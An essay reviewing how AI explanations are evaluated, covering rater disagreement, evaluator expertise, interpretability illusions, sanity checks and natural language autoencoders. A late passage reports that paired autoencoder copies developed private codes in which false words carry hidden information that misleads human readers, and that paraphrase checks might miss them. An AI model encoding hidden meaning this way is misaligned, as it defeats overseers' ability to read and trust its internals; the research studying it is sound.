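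Committing to an answer first is not always enough. All participants in the Jones experiments recorded an answer and a confidence rating before they talked to the adviser, and without feedback about nine in ten still changed their minds on questions they were unsure of. Deciding first gives people something to compare the advice with, but they still need the knowledge to tell which is right. It probably works best where people could judge the case themselves with some effort, as with the carbohydrates in a meal.

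Asking readers to explain the model would be a different kind of forcing. Before approving a rejection, the loan officer might have to write down what the model would decide if the applicant earned more but lived at the same address. Work by Rozenblit and Keil and by Chromik and colleagues suggests that answering such a question would lower the officer's sense of understanding. Neither study tested whether people then check more carefully.

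All of these methods take effort. A 30-second wait for each case would add an hour and forty minutes to the workday of someone who reviews 200 cases a day. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose a design by user preference would tend to reject the most effective ones.

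## How judgments of the same explanation differ between evaluators

Suppose a lender has three explanations for rejecting a loan application: a single reason ("your income was too low"), a counterfactual that gives the smallest pay rise that would have led to approval, and a full list of SHAP values. The applicant and a loan officer both like the single reason best and the list least. A developer repairing the model ranks them in the opposite order. Each person sees a clear difference between the explanations, but the average ranks are 1.67, 2 and 2.33, so a researcher who looked only at averages might conclude that the explanations differ little.

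Most experiments on explanations report averages like these. What an average means depends on how far evaluators agree and why they disagree.

### How to measure agreement

Kendall's W measures how far several people agree on a ranking. It is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if the items all end up with the same total. For m people who rank n items without ties:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Each item's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. In the lender's case the totals are 5, 6 and 7 and their average is 6, so S is 2 and W is 24/216, or 0.11. If the developer had agreed with the other two, the totals would have been 3, 6 and 9, and W would have been 1.

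People who rank at random still agree a little by chance, so their expected W is 1/m, or 0.33 for three people. The lender's W of 0.11 is lower because the developer's order is the exact reverse of the others'.

### Low agreement in fact-checking studies

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, asked 12 online workers to rank explanations of why a model was more or less certain about a verdict on a factual claim. Each of the 40 claims had three explanations, one from an ordinary prompt and two from versions of a new method called CLUE. Each worker ranked the explanations for ten claims, so about three people judged each claim. The study is also a chapter of the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

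For overall quality, W was .005, .158, .01 and .002 in the four sets. It was higher for some other criteria in one set, including .494 for whether the explanation covered the important points. The overall quality figures are so far below 0.33 that Sun and colleagues may have calculated W across claims instead of separately for the three people who judged each claim. A low W would then mean that nobody consistently favoured one method, not that people disagreed about a particular claim.

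The average ranks also show hardly any shared preference. For overall quality, the ordinary prompt averaged 1.97 and the two versions of CLUE averaged 1.91 and 1.93. The paper nevertheless reports that people consistently preferred CLUE, whose explanations came first on overall quality 67.8% of the time. That figure seems to combine both versions, and one of CLUE's two explanations would come first among the three 67% of the time by chance. The evidence for CLUE is stronger on other criteria, such as avoiding irrelevant information, where its explanations came first 76.2% of the time.

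An automatic test of whether explanations tended to mention the words that most affected the model's uncertainty showed a clearer difference between the methods. On one of the two datasets, the ordinary prompt scored −0.080, meaning that its explanations mentioned influential words less often than uninfluential ones, while the versions of CLUE scored 0.089 and 0.102. These correlations are small, but if the test is sound, the explanations differed in faithfulness in a way that the rankings of overall quality barely reflected.

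In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) had three annotators rank explanations of the verdicts on 40 claims. A journalist had written one explanation for each claim, and two computer models had produced the others by picking sentences from a longer article. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for agreement below chance. Alpha was 0.32 for overall quality, 0.26 for coverage, 0.18 for avoiding redundancy and −0.1 for avoiding contradictions. All four scores were below 0.67 to 0.8, which the paper gives as the usual range for acceptable agreement.

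The table shows each annotator's average ranks for avoiding contradictions, where a lower number is better.

| Annotator | Journalist's explanation | Model trained only to explain | Model trained to explain and give verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.13 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| Second | 2.18 | 1.63 | 1.92 |
| Third | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Average | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 |

The averages were close, but two of the three annotators thought the journalist's explanations contradicted the fact check least, and the third thought they contradicted it most.

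People can also disagree about what an explanation implies. In a second task, pairs of annotators read an explanation and used it to judge whether the claim was true or false. They disagreed on 47% of the journalist's explanations, compared with 40% and 43% for the two models, although all three annotators in the first task had ranked the journalist's explanations best for overall quality.

Atanasova and colleagues point out that comparable studies often don't report agreement at all, so low agreement is not a reason to dismiss these two studies in favour of others.

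### Noise, standards and needs

Evaluators can disagree for at least three reasons. Their judgments may be noisy, so the same person would answer differently next week. They may apply different standards; for example, one person may mark more harshly or care more about brevity. Or they may need the explanation for different purposes, as the applicant and the developer do.

A simple model of ratings helps to separate these:

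rating = overall average + shared quality + leniency + personal fit + noise

Shared quality is the part of a judgment that depends only on the explanation, and leniency is the part that depends only on the evaluator. Personal fit is how much a particular evaluator likes a particular explanation beyond what the other terms predict. It includes the evaluator's tastes and needs.

Researchers can estimate how lenient each evaluator is if everyone rates the same explanations. Asking for rankings instead mostly removes differences in leniency, because even a harsh evaluator has to put something first, but some evaluators may still give more ties than others. In a study by Atanasova and colleagues, one of the three annotators gave ranks for overall quality that averaged 1.67, compared with 1.90 and 1.93 for the other two. Ranking three explanations without ties would give an average of 2, so this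 annotator probably gave more ties. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that ties explain some of the low agreement between annotators.

Researchers have to show each person some explanations twice to tell whether evaluators disagree because different explanations suit different people or because their judgments are noisy. If evaluators contradict their own earlier judgments as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is noise.

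Researchers can test whether evaluators' needs affect which explanations they prefer by randomly assigning them different tasks. Half of the participants might prepare an appeal against a rejected loan while the other half look for a fault in the model, with both groups seeing the same explanations. If the two groups then prefer different explanations, the difference in task is the cause. Comparing real applicants with real developers is more realistic but gives weaker evidence about the effect of needs, because those groups also differ in training, age and many other ways.

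The cause of the disagreement determines what researchers should do about it. If the cause is independent noise, recruiting more evaluators would fix the problem. Suppose shared quality accounts for 10% of the variation in single ratings and noise accounts for the rest. Shared quality would then account for 25% of the variation in the averages with three evaluators per explanation, and 77% with 30. If evaluators disagree because they have different needs, recruiting more of them only gives a more precise average for that particular mix of people. In the lender's case, a panel with three developers instead of one would rank the list of SHAP values first.

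### People with and without AI training

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The study follows a design proposed in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), in which two related groups, such as the engineers and passengers of self-driving cars, receive the same explanation.

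Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that moved identically but displayed different text. One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only stated its action ("I will stand still"). The third displayed five unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of the future reward from each possible action. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable their explanations were.

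Overall, people ranked the robot that gave reasons highest and the one that displayed numbers lowest. The two groups differed significantly in how they ranked the robots, except for the one that gave reasons. The AI students had about 2.2 times the online workers' odds of ranking the robot that displayed numbers higher, and the online workers had about twice the AI students' odds of ranking the robot that made plain statements higher.

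The AI students found the plain statements easier to understand than the numbers, yet ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work, and thought the numbers could help them find faults, even though they didn't yet know what the numbers meant. Some online workers were also impressed, but because they couldn't understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

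The AI students looked for information that would help them diagnose a failure, while the online workers valued confirmation that the robot was doing what it had announced, which the plain statements provided. This is the study's clearest evidence that the disagreement comes from different needs and not just noise. However, the evidence comes from participants' written comments, and the researchers did not assign needs to the participants.

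Ehsan and colleagues call the faith in numbers unwarranted, which seems right about participants who had no idea what the numbers meant. But the numbers were the only text taken directly from the robots' decision process. All three robots chose the action with the highest number, as a few students worked out. A separate text generator wrote the popular reasons, imitating what a person might have been thinking. The students therefore correctly suspected that the numbers had something to do with the decision, but they also thought they could use them to find out why one action had a higher value than another, which the numbers don't show.

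AI training may not explain all of the difference between the groups. They were similar in age and education, but one consisted of students at a single university and the other of paid online workers. Training also doesn't always have the same effect. Neuroscience experts were less impressed than other people by irrelevant neuroscience in explanations, whereas AI training seems to have made people more impressed by unlabelled numbers.

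### Data scientists and their own tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether professionals do better with tools made for them. They watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company, then surveyed 197 others with machine learning experience. Participants examined a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used charts of SHAP values. Others used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can read its workings directly.

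The researchers had built six common problems into the observed task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a sudden peak in predicted income at that age. Only 4 of the 11 people questioned the peak. One person said that the explanation clearly showed the effect of being 38 and that it "makes sense", but admitted not knowing why. On average, people found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

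Some people trusted the tools because other people used them. One participant did not fully understand what SHAP values were, but reasoned that the tool was popular and must show them for a reason.

In the survey, half of the participants saw false explanations, in which the names of the inputs on a chart were rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Compared with participants who saw the real charts, they were just as confident that the explanation was reasonable but less confident that the model was. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and blamed the model for a fault in the explanation. Someone who rejects a faithful heat map because it highlights a ship makes the opposite mistake, blaming the explanation for a fault in the model. In both cases, evaluators can't tell from the chart or heat map alone where the fault lies.

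Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the scores meant in charts explaining single predictions, and more than half did not understand the scores at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. Even so, about two thirds leaned towards thinking the model was ready for use.

Experience with machine learning helped somewhat. People with more of it read the charts more accurately and were less inclined to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations were reasonable, but this correlation was weak (−0.17), accounting for only about 3% of the variation in confidence. People who used the GAM read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong.

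### Three kinds of expertise

The participants in the survey by Kaur and colleagues knew about machine learning but mostly did not know the explanation method they were shown. Evaluators also differ in how well they know the subject the model is applied to. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) gives the example of a model that classifies medical records. Its developers usually know too little medicine to judge whether it relies on sensible words, so they may need doctors to review the explanations. The doctors can tell when a word is irrelevant to a diagnosis but may not know how the software calculated the word's score.

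A study that describes its evaluators only as "experts" therefore leaves out something important, because each kind of knowledge exposes different errors.

| What the evaluator knows | What they might notice | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Low income is an odd reason to reject a well-paid applicant. | The model really used the postcode. |
| Machine learning | The model may have learned a misleading pattern from old loans. | A SHAP score doesn't give the effect of a pay rise. |
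| SHAP | The score compares this applicant's result with the model's average output. | The stated reason makes no sense to a lender. |

People can be overconfident in one area because they are competent in another. The AI students' coursework gave them good reason to think they could work with numbers, but no way to identify these particular numbers. Benk and Miller's results suggest that subject knowledge may also improve people's judgment without making them more cautious.

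### Thinking style and appetite for detail

Evaluators with the same training can want different amounts of detail. In *Explanation Fiends and Foes* (2013), a study of consumer products, Fernbach and colleagues related this difference to the cognitive reflection test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* explains that people who reach the right answer have often thought of the tempting one first. People who stop at the tempting answer are less aware of an alternative.

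One product was a tinted food wrapper. According to University of Colorado Boulder (2012), people the researchers call explanation foes felt they understood the wrapper well, and liked it, after reading only that its white colour keeps out light that spoils food. More detail lowered their sense of understanding and their opinion of a product. Explanation fiends, who tended to score higher on the test, wanted the detail and liked products more when they got it. Only details about how the product works had this effect.

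When they had to explain a product themselves, foes became willing to pay less for it, while fiends became willing to pay more. The researchers suggest that detail, like having to explain something, shows foes that they understand less than they thought. If so, a foe's low rating of a detailed explanation could be a sign that the explanation corrected a false impression.

Suppose half of a panel rates a short explanation 6 out of 7 and a detailed one 3, and the other half does the reverse. Both explanations average 4.5. A researcher who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that detail doesn't matter, even though every evaluator rated the two explanations three points apart.

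It is less clear that thinking style matters much for explanations of models. It did affect how much people gained from cognitive forcing, but *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) found that very few personal characteristics were related to how people used, understood and trusted a system that flags inappropriate comments. Among its 149 participants, only age and the personality trait of openness were related to how well people actually understood the system. Results about food wrappers may not carry over to software, and it would be premature to design a separate explanation for each personality.

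### Whether quality depends on the reader

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that an explanation has no quality independent of the person receiving it, because explaining means that "someone explains something to someone". A perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to a person who speaks only English. The same heat map may suit a developer and baffle a customer.

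They conclude that quality is intersubjective, meaning that it is fixed only relative to a group of similar people. Researchers can still measure it objectively within a suitable group, such as developers who have to find faults, so it isn't a matter of individual taste. But a result for one group is weak evidence about another, and a single score for "people in general" may not describe anyone.

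This argument is persuasive about plausibility and usefulness, but faithfulness doesn't vary with the reader. If the model rejected an applicant because of their postcode, an explanation that cites income is false whether an applicant, a judge or a developer reads it. Schuff and colleagues can accept this, because they explicitly set faithfulness aside and discuss only the qualities that people can perceive without access to the model.

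Their own example supports the reply. They imagine an explanation that is faithful to one system and convinces its users, and then replace that system with one that reaches its decisions differently. The explanation is still as convincing, but it is no longer faithful. If we instead keep the system and the explanation the same and change the reader, the explanation may become less convincing, but it is just as faithful as before.

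Readers may interpret the same explanation differently, so even a correct chart can leave some of them with a false belief. Some of the surveyed data scientists, for example, mistook SHAP scores for predictions. Researchers therefore have to specify what an explanation means before they can test whether it is faithful. How faithful it needs to be depends on its purpose. A summary that leaves out minor influences might be good enough for an applicant but not for an auditor. Even so, agreement among readers does not establish what the model did.

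For the same reason, high agreement would not show that an explanation is accurate. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study largely agreed about the bail model because they had the same expectations and saw the same misleading evidence.

### What to report about evaluators

Readers can't tell whom a result applies to unless researchers describe their participants in more detail than job titles and self-ratings. Kaur and colleagues selected survey participants by self-rated machine learning experience, but most could not describe the charts. Ehsan and colleagues also gave participants a knowledge test, written with the course's teaching staff, which is better evidence that their groups differed in knowledge.

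A study that asks people to judge explanations should report:

- how the researchers found the evaluators, and what each person knows about the subject, AI and the explanation method, preferably from a short test
- what the evaluators had to use the explanation for, and whether the researchers assigned that purpose
- how many people judged each explanation, and whether anyone judged the same one twice
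- an agreement statistic, with an account of how the researchers calculated it and the value that random answers would produce
- results for each group, or for each evaluator if there are only a few, alongside the average
- whether the explanations were faithful, and how the researchers established this without asking the evaluators

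## Interpretability researchers misled by convincing findings

Most evaluators can only accept or reject a finished explanation, while interpretability researchers can examine the model's internals and test their findings. But these researchers also judge evidence by whether it makes sense to them, and some of their methods have produced convincing results that had little to do with the model.

A typical mistake is to name a component of a network, such as a neuron, based only on the inputs that activate it most. The researcher runs a large collection of texts or pictures through the network and names the neuron after what the top ten or twenty have in common, without looking for inputs that fit the name but don't activate the neuron, or inputs that activate it but don't fit the name.

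*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warned that a striking picture can make researchers feel they understand a network, whether or not the picture is faithful. The paper describes a neuron that responds to random static. A program that searches for the picture that activates this neuron most strongly may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Someone who saw only the square would probably conclude that the neuron detects grey.

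### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) were nearly misled by their own findings while working on *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Their pilot work on one collection of sentences suggested clear meanings for many neurons in BERT, an early language model. Many of those meanings disappeared when they tried another collection.

Their main example is neuron 221. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The sentences from novels that activated it most described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had used only Quora would have had what looked like good evidence that the neuron responded to song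 titles.

The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been selected. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. But they also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets that scored highest on a random direction, an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons that nobody has reason to think is meaningful. The samples were small (25 sets for neurons, 33 for random directions and 29 random sets), but they suggest that a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron stands for a concept.

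Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. In the same way, the ten northernmost houses in a country may all stand in one village and share a style of roof, although "north" doesn't mean that style. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the extreme differ between collections. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections tested.

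"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" found that some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction, so it doesn't conclude that directions in BERT are meaningless. This was true of 27% of the word-neuron pairs tested in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7% showed a steady change in both. The paper recommends testing an interpretation on several collections of text before believing it.

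### What the strongest activations leave out

Even with more collections, researchers can't measure a description's precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron, if they look only at the inputs that activate the neuron most. They can learn something about its recall, the share of activating inputs that the description fits.

Suppose a neuron responds to black spots on a white background. It is active on 400 of 10,000 pictures, and the ten that activate it most strongly all show Dalmatians. The table compares four descriptions of the neuron, treating it as either active or inactive.

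| Description | Fits the top ten | Pictures it fits | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | Correlation with activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black spots on white | 10 of 10 | 400 | 400 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Dalmatians | 10 of 10 | 100 | 100 | 25% | 100% | 0.49 |
| Dogs | 10 of 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 25% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Physical objects | 10 of 10 | 9,500 | 400 | 100% | 4% | 0.05 |

A person who sees only the top ten would give all four descriptions full marks. "Dogs" is wrong about most dogs and misses the dominoes, but neither fault is visible in the top ten. "Physical objects" has perfect recall even though it is a nearly empty description. The top ten are also a poor sample for estimating recall because they exclude every weaker activation.

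*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier human studies on these grounds and proposes a different task. Online workers mark whether each picture contains what the explanation describes. The researchers then estimate the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activity across the whole collection, which penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow.

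Paying three workers to mark every picture would cost about $600 per description. Most pictures contain neither the thing described nor much activity, so they contribute little to the estimate. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used another model to predict which pictures mattered, showed workers those more often, and reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This cut the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 30.

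Workers also mislabeled about 13% of pictures, which is a serious problem when the thing described is rare. If it appears in 100 of 10,000 pictures, one worker would correctly mark about 87 pictures and wrongly mark about 1,287. Majority voting doesn't solve this. If workers err independently at that rate and two out of three mark a picture, the probability that the thing is there is only 6%, by Bayes' rule. If all three mark it, the probability is 75%. Using these probabilities instead of votes cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two changes lowered the cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720.

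In that study of two vision models, the best descriptions overall came from a method that writes weighted sums, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It beat other recent methods in which a language model writes the descriptions. But even a high correlation applies only to the pictures in the collection, and it shows when a neuron is active, not what the rest of the network uses it for.

### Scores earned without reading the description

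Many researchers now have language models score descriptions, which is cheaper than paying people. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested how well a simple rule could do on the same tasks if it ignored the description.

The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of features. Researchers find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. In one common test, the scorer reads a description and a set of text snippets, some in which the feature is active and some in which it is inactive. Each snippet has some words or word fragments marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description.

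The program that prepares the snippets marks them in a way that reveals whether the feature is active. When the feature is active, the program marks only the strongly activating parts, an average of 1.9 per snippet. When it is inactive, there is nothing to mark, so the program adds a fixed number of marks based on a looser count of activity elsewhere, an average of 3.6. A rule that is given this fixed number and only counts marks scored 0.969, where guessing would score 0.5. The language models, which read the descriptions, scored 0.838.

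Having the number gives the rule a large advantage, but the rule doesn't depend on it entirely. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, a version of the rule that used only the marks in the snippets scored 0.902, while the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of features from another model, the same version had no clear advantage.

Chen found a different shortcut in the data that OpenAI released with its descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. The files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting high activity for those five and none for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it couldn't have used this shortcut, but the comparison shows that a correlation of 0.160 is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

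When Chen rebuilt the snippets so that the number of marks gave no clue to the answer, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the score of the one original scorer that could be retested barely changed. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the language models were counting marks. On newly prepared text, a commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with a feature's activity when the model was given the right description, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's description. At least some descriptions therefore contain real information.

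Chen also found no evidence that the giveaways had changed which features or methods rank highest, but this is weak reassurance because the test for such damage missed a deliberately planted giveaway in all 200 trials. Chen recommends that every paper report, alongside its own score, the best score obtainable without the description. That score would serve as a control for automated scoring, as a placebic explanation does in an experiment with people.

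Chen also cites two studies that raise a more basic doubt. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders applied to networks with random weights got scores close to those for trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with random feature directions also scored close to trained autoencoders.

### Findings from untrained networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) popularized comparing a trained network with a random one. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so if a saliency map shows what the network learned to look for, replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map.

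The researchers randomised networks layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and redrew the maps at each stage. Two of the methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced the same maps however many layers were randomised, so they failed.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so a network could only memorise them and did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as a person might expect. The methods that failed gave results much like those of an edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data. Leavitt and Morcos point out that people's eyes are drawn to edges too, so these methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear" whether or not it was true.

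Some methods produced maps that looked right but failed numerical comparison. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies a measure of the network's sensitivity by the input image, so the image remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the shape of a small bird in its maps after randomising several blocks of layers. But the signs of the map's values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, had lost their relation to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers changed. An analyst who judged the maps by eye could have accepted one from a network that had learned nothing useful.

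Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence that a method's explanations are faithful, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless dots would also pass. Researchers still use it. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that the correlation between its explanations before and after randomisation was about zero, while the model's accuracy on bird photographs fell from 92% to 1.5%. This shows that the paper's method does not ignore the network. The paper's stronger evidence is that the parts of each explanation added up to the model's actual output score, apart from rounding error.

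*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the comparison to the rest of the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. According to the paper, several methods can also give convincing results for networks with random weights:

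- feature attribution, in the form of the saliency maps above
- probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as sentiment from a network's internal state
- sparse autoencoders, which find features that look interpretable
- circuit discovery, which looks for the part of a network that carries out a task
- causal abstraction, which matches internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm

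In the paper's demonstration, a BERT network with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Parts of its internal activity correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations, but it would leave effects that are clearly better than chance even when a random network does just as well.

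The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should specify which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers should also report their uncertainty and run the same method on alternatives, such as randomised copies of the network. A few copies can be enough. If the real network gives a stronger result than every one of 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

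One objection is that an untrained network can have real structure. Even with random weights, "tedious" and "delightful" produce different patterns of activity, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The network's state then does carry information about sentiment, but it is a mistake to claim that the network learned about sentiment or uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this distinction and lists ignoring it as a separate kind of failure, in which researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. A fully random network is therefore the right comparison for claims about what training added, but other claims need different comparisons, such as randomising one block of layers or shuffling the labels.

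Random baselines also can't show which of several explanations is right. Suppose a lender's model has two separate routes to rejecting an applicant, each sufficient on its own. A researcher who studies either route in isolation will find that it fully accounts for the rejection. If the researcher blocks that route instead, the model still rejects the applicant through the other, so the blocked route looks irrelevant. The paper describes this ambiguity as the deeper problem and recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well. Criteria such as simplicity can narrow the choice, but the paper cites work in which many incompatible circuits remained after researchers had selected for both faithfulness and small size.

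The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. This is reasonable, but naming a neuron after the ten inputs that activate it most is also exploratory, and it becomes a problem when others repeat the name as a finding. The paper makes an argument rather than surveying published findings, so it doesn't show how many of them would fail its tests.

### Text that rebuilds a state without describing it

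Natural language autoencoders seem to come with their own test. One copy of a model turns an internal state into text, and if a second copy can rebuild the state from that text alone, the text must contain a good deal of information about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

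FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt states) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean state)

Perfect rebuilding scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

But a text can identify a state without describing it correctly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a text saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the second copy to rebuild the state. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score, and a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, could score just as well. People read the text for its claims, but the score only measures how close the rebuilt state is to the original,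 not whether those claims are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text even to be related in meaning to the state. They begin training with summaries written by Claude because some early runs without them degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They also found that the explanations made false claims about the input at a substantial rate. That rate stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined.

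Reconstruction is somewhat sensitive to truth, since deleting true claims from an explanation increased the error more than deleting false ones. But the trend was noisy, and the researchers call the second copy only a weak check on individual claims. False claims on a related subject also mattered more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the score rewards being close instead of being right. All the claims in this test were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it.

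*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested how much falsehood the method tolerates. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and started training one autoencoder on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. A language model then judged whether the explanations were true of the input text. The last row gives Anthropic's figures, from a different judge.

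| Autoencoder | FVE | Claims judged true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen, false start | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% of themes, 28% of names, 24% of details |

The state could be rebuilt nearly as well from almost entirely false explanations as from ordinary ones, and the autoencoder with the most accurate explanations had the lowest fraction of variance explained (FVE). In the ordinary Qwen version, training reduced the share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%.

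The false explanations were partly correct, as they usually quoted the last word of the input accurately. That may have been enough for reconstruction, since an autoencoder whose starting summaries covered only the end of the input reached an FVE of 0.67. Training also removed material that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence to every starting summary stating that Carthage must be destroyed, it soon vanished from the explanations. But training does not seem to remove false claims.

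In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced single claims with false alternatives and checked whether reconstruction got worse. In a released autoencoder for the same Qwen model, reconstruction clearly got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is known to be there. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it apparently relied on the gist.

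A false claim can also help reconstruction. In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew all the facts, the two copies consistently developed private codes, in which a false word reliably stood for something about the state. The second copy could interpret the word because the two had trained together, but the word would mislead a human reader. When Dingeto replaced the second copy with one that had trained separately, reconstruction largely stopped depending on the false words but still depended on the true ones.

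Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. Their test would catch codes that depend on exact wording, but it could miss codes like Dingeto's, because a good translation preserves false claims. Nobody has shown that such codes occur in the Claude autoencoders.

The explanations can still be useful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that a language model given only the explanations from four autoencoders released by Anthropic could pick the true continuation of the original text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in those explanations. In an example from one of the researchers' own autoencoders, the text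 gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that the passage is about somebody's real name, but offers Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell as the name.

A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model's state. For example, a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" doesn't appear in the input until the model writes the line. The figures from Lek and colleagues therefore don't measure faithfulness directly. Their team also found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic's team had found a flat rate of false claims, but the two teams used different models and measures. Lek and colleagues limited the increase by modifying the training method, so better reconstruction may not have to come with more unsupported claims.

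The best evidence for the method comes from checks outside it. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which translated prompts were paired with untranslated answers. In the rhyming example, they changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse", rebuilt a state from each version, and used the difference between the two to alter Claude's own state. Claude then used the new rhyme about half the time.

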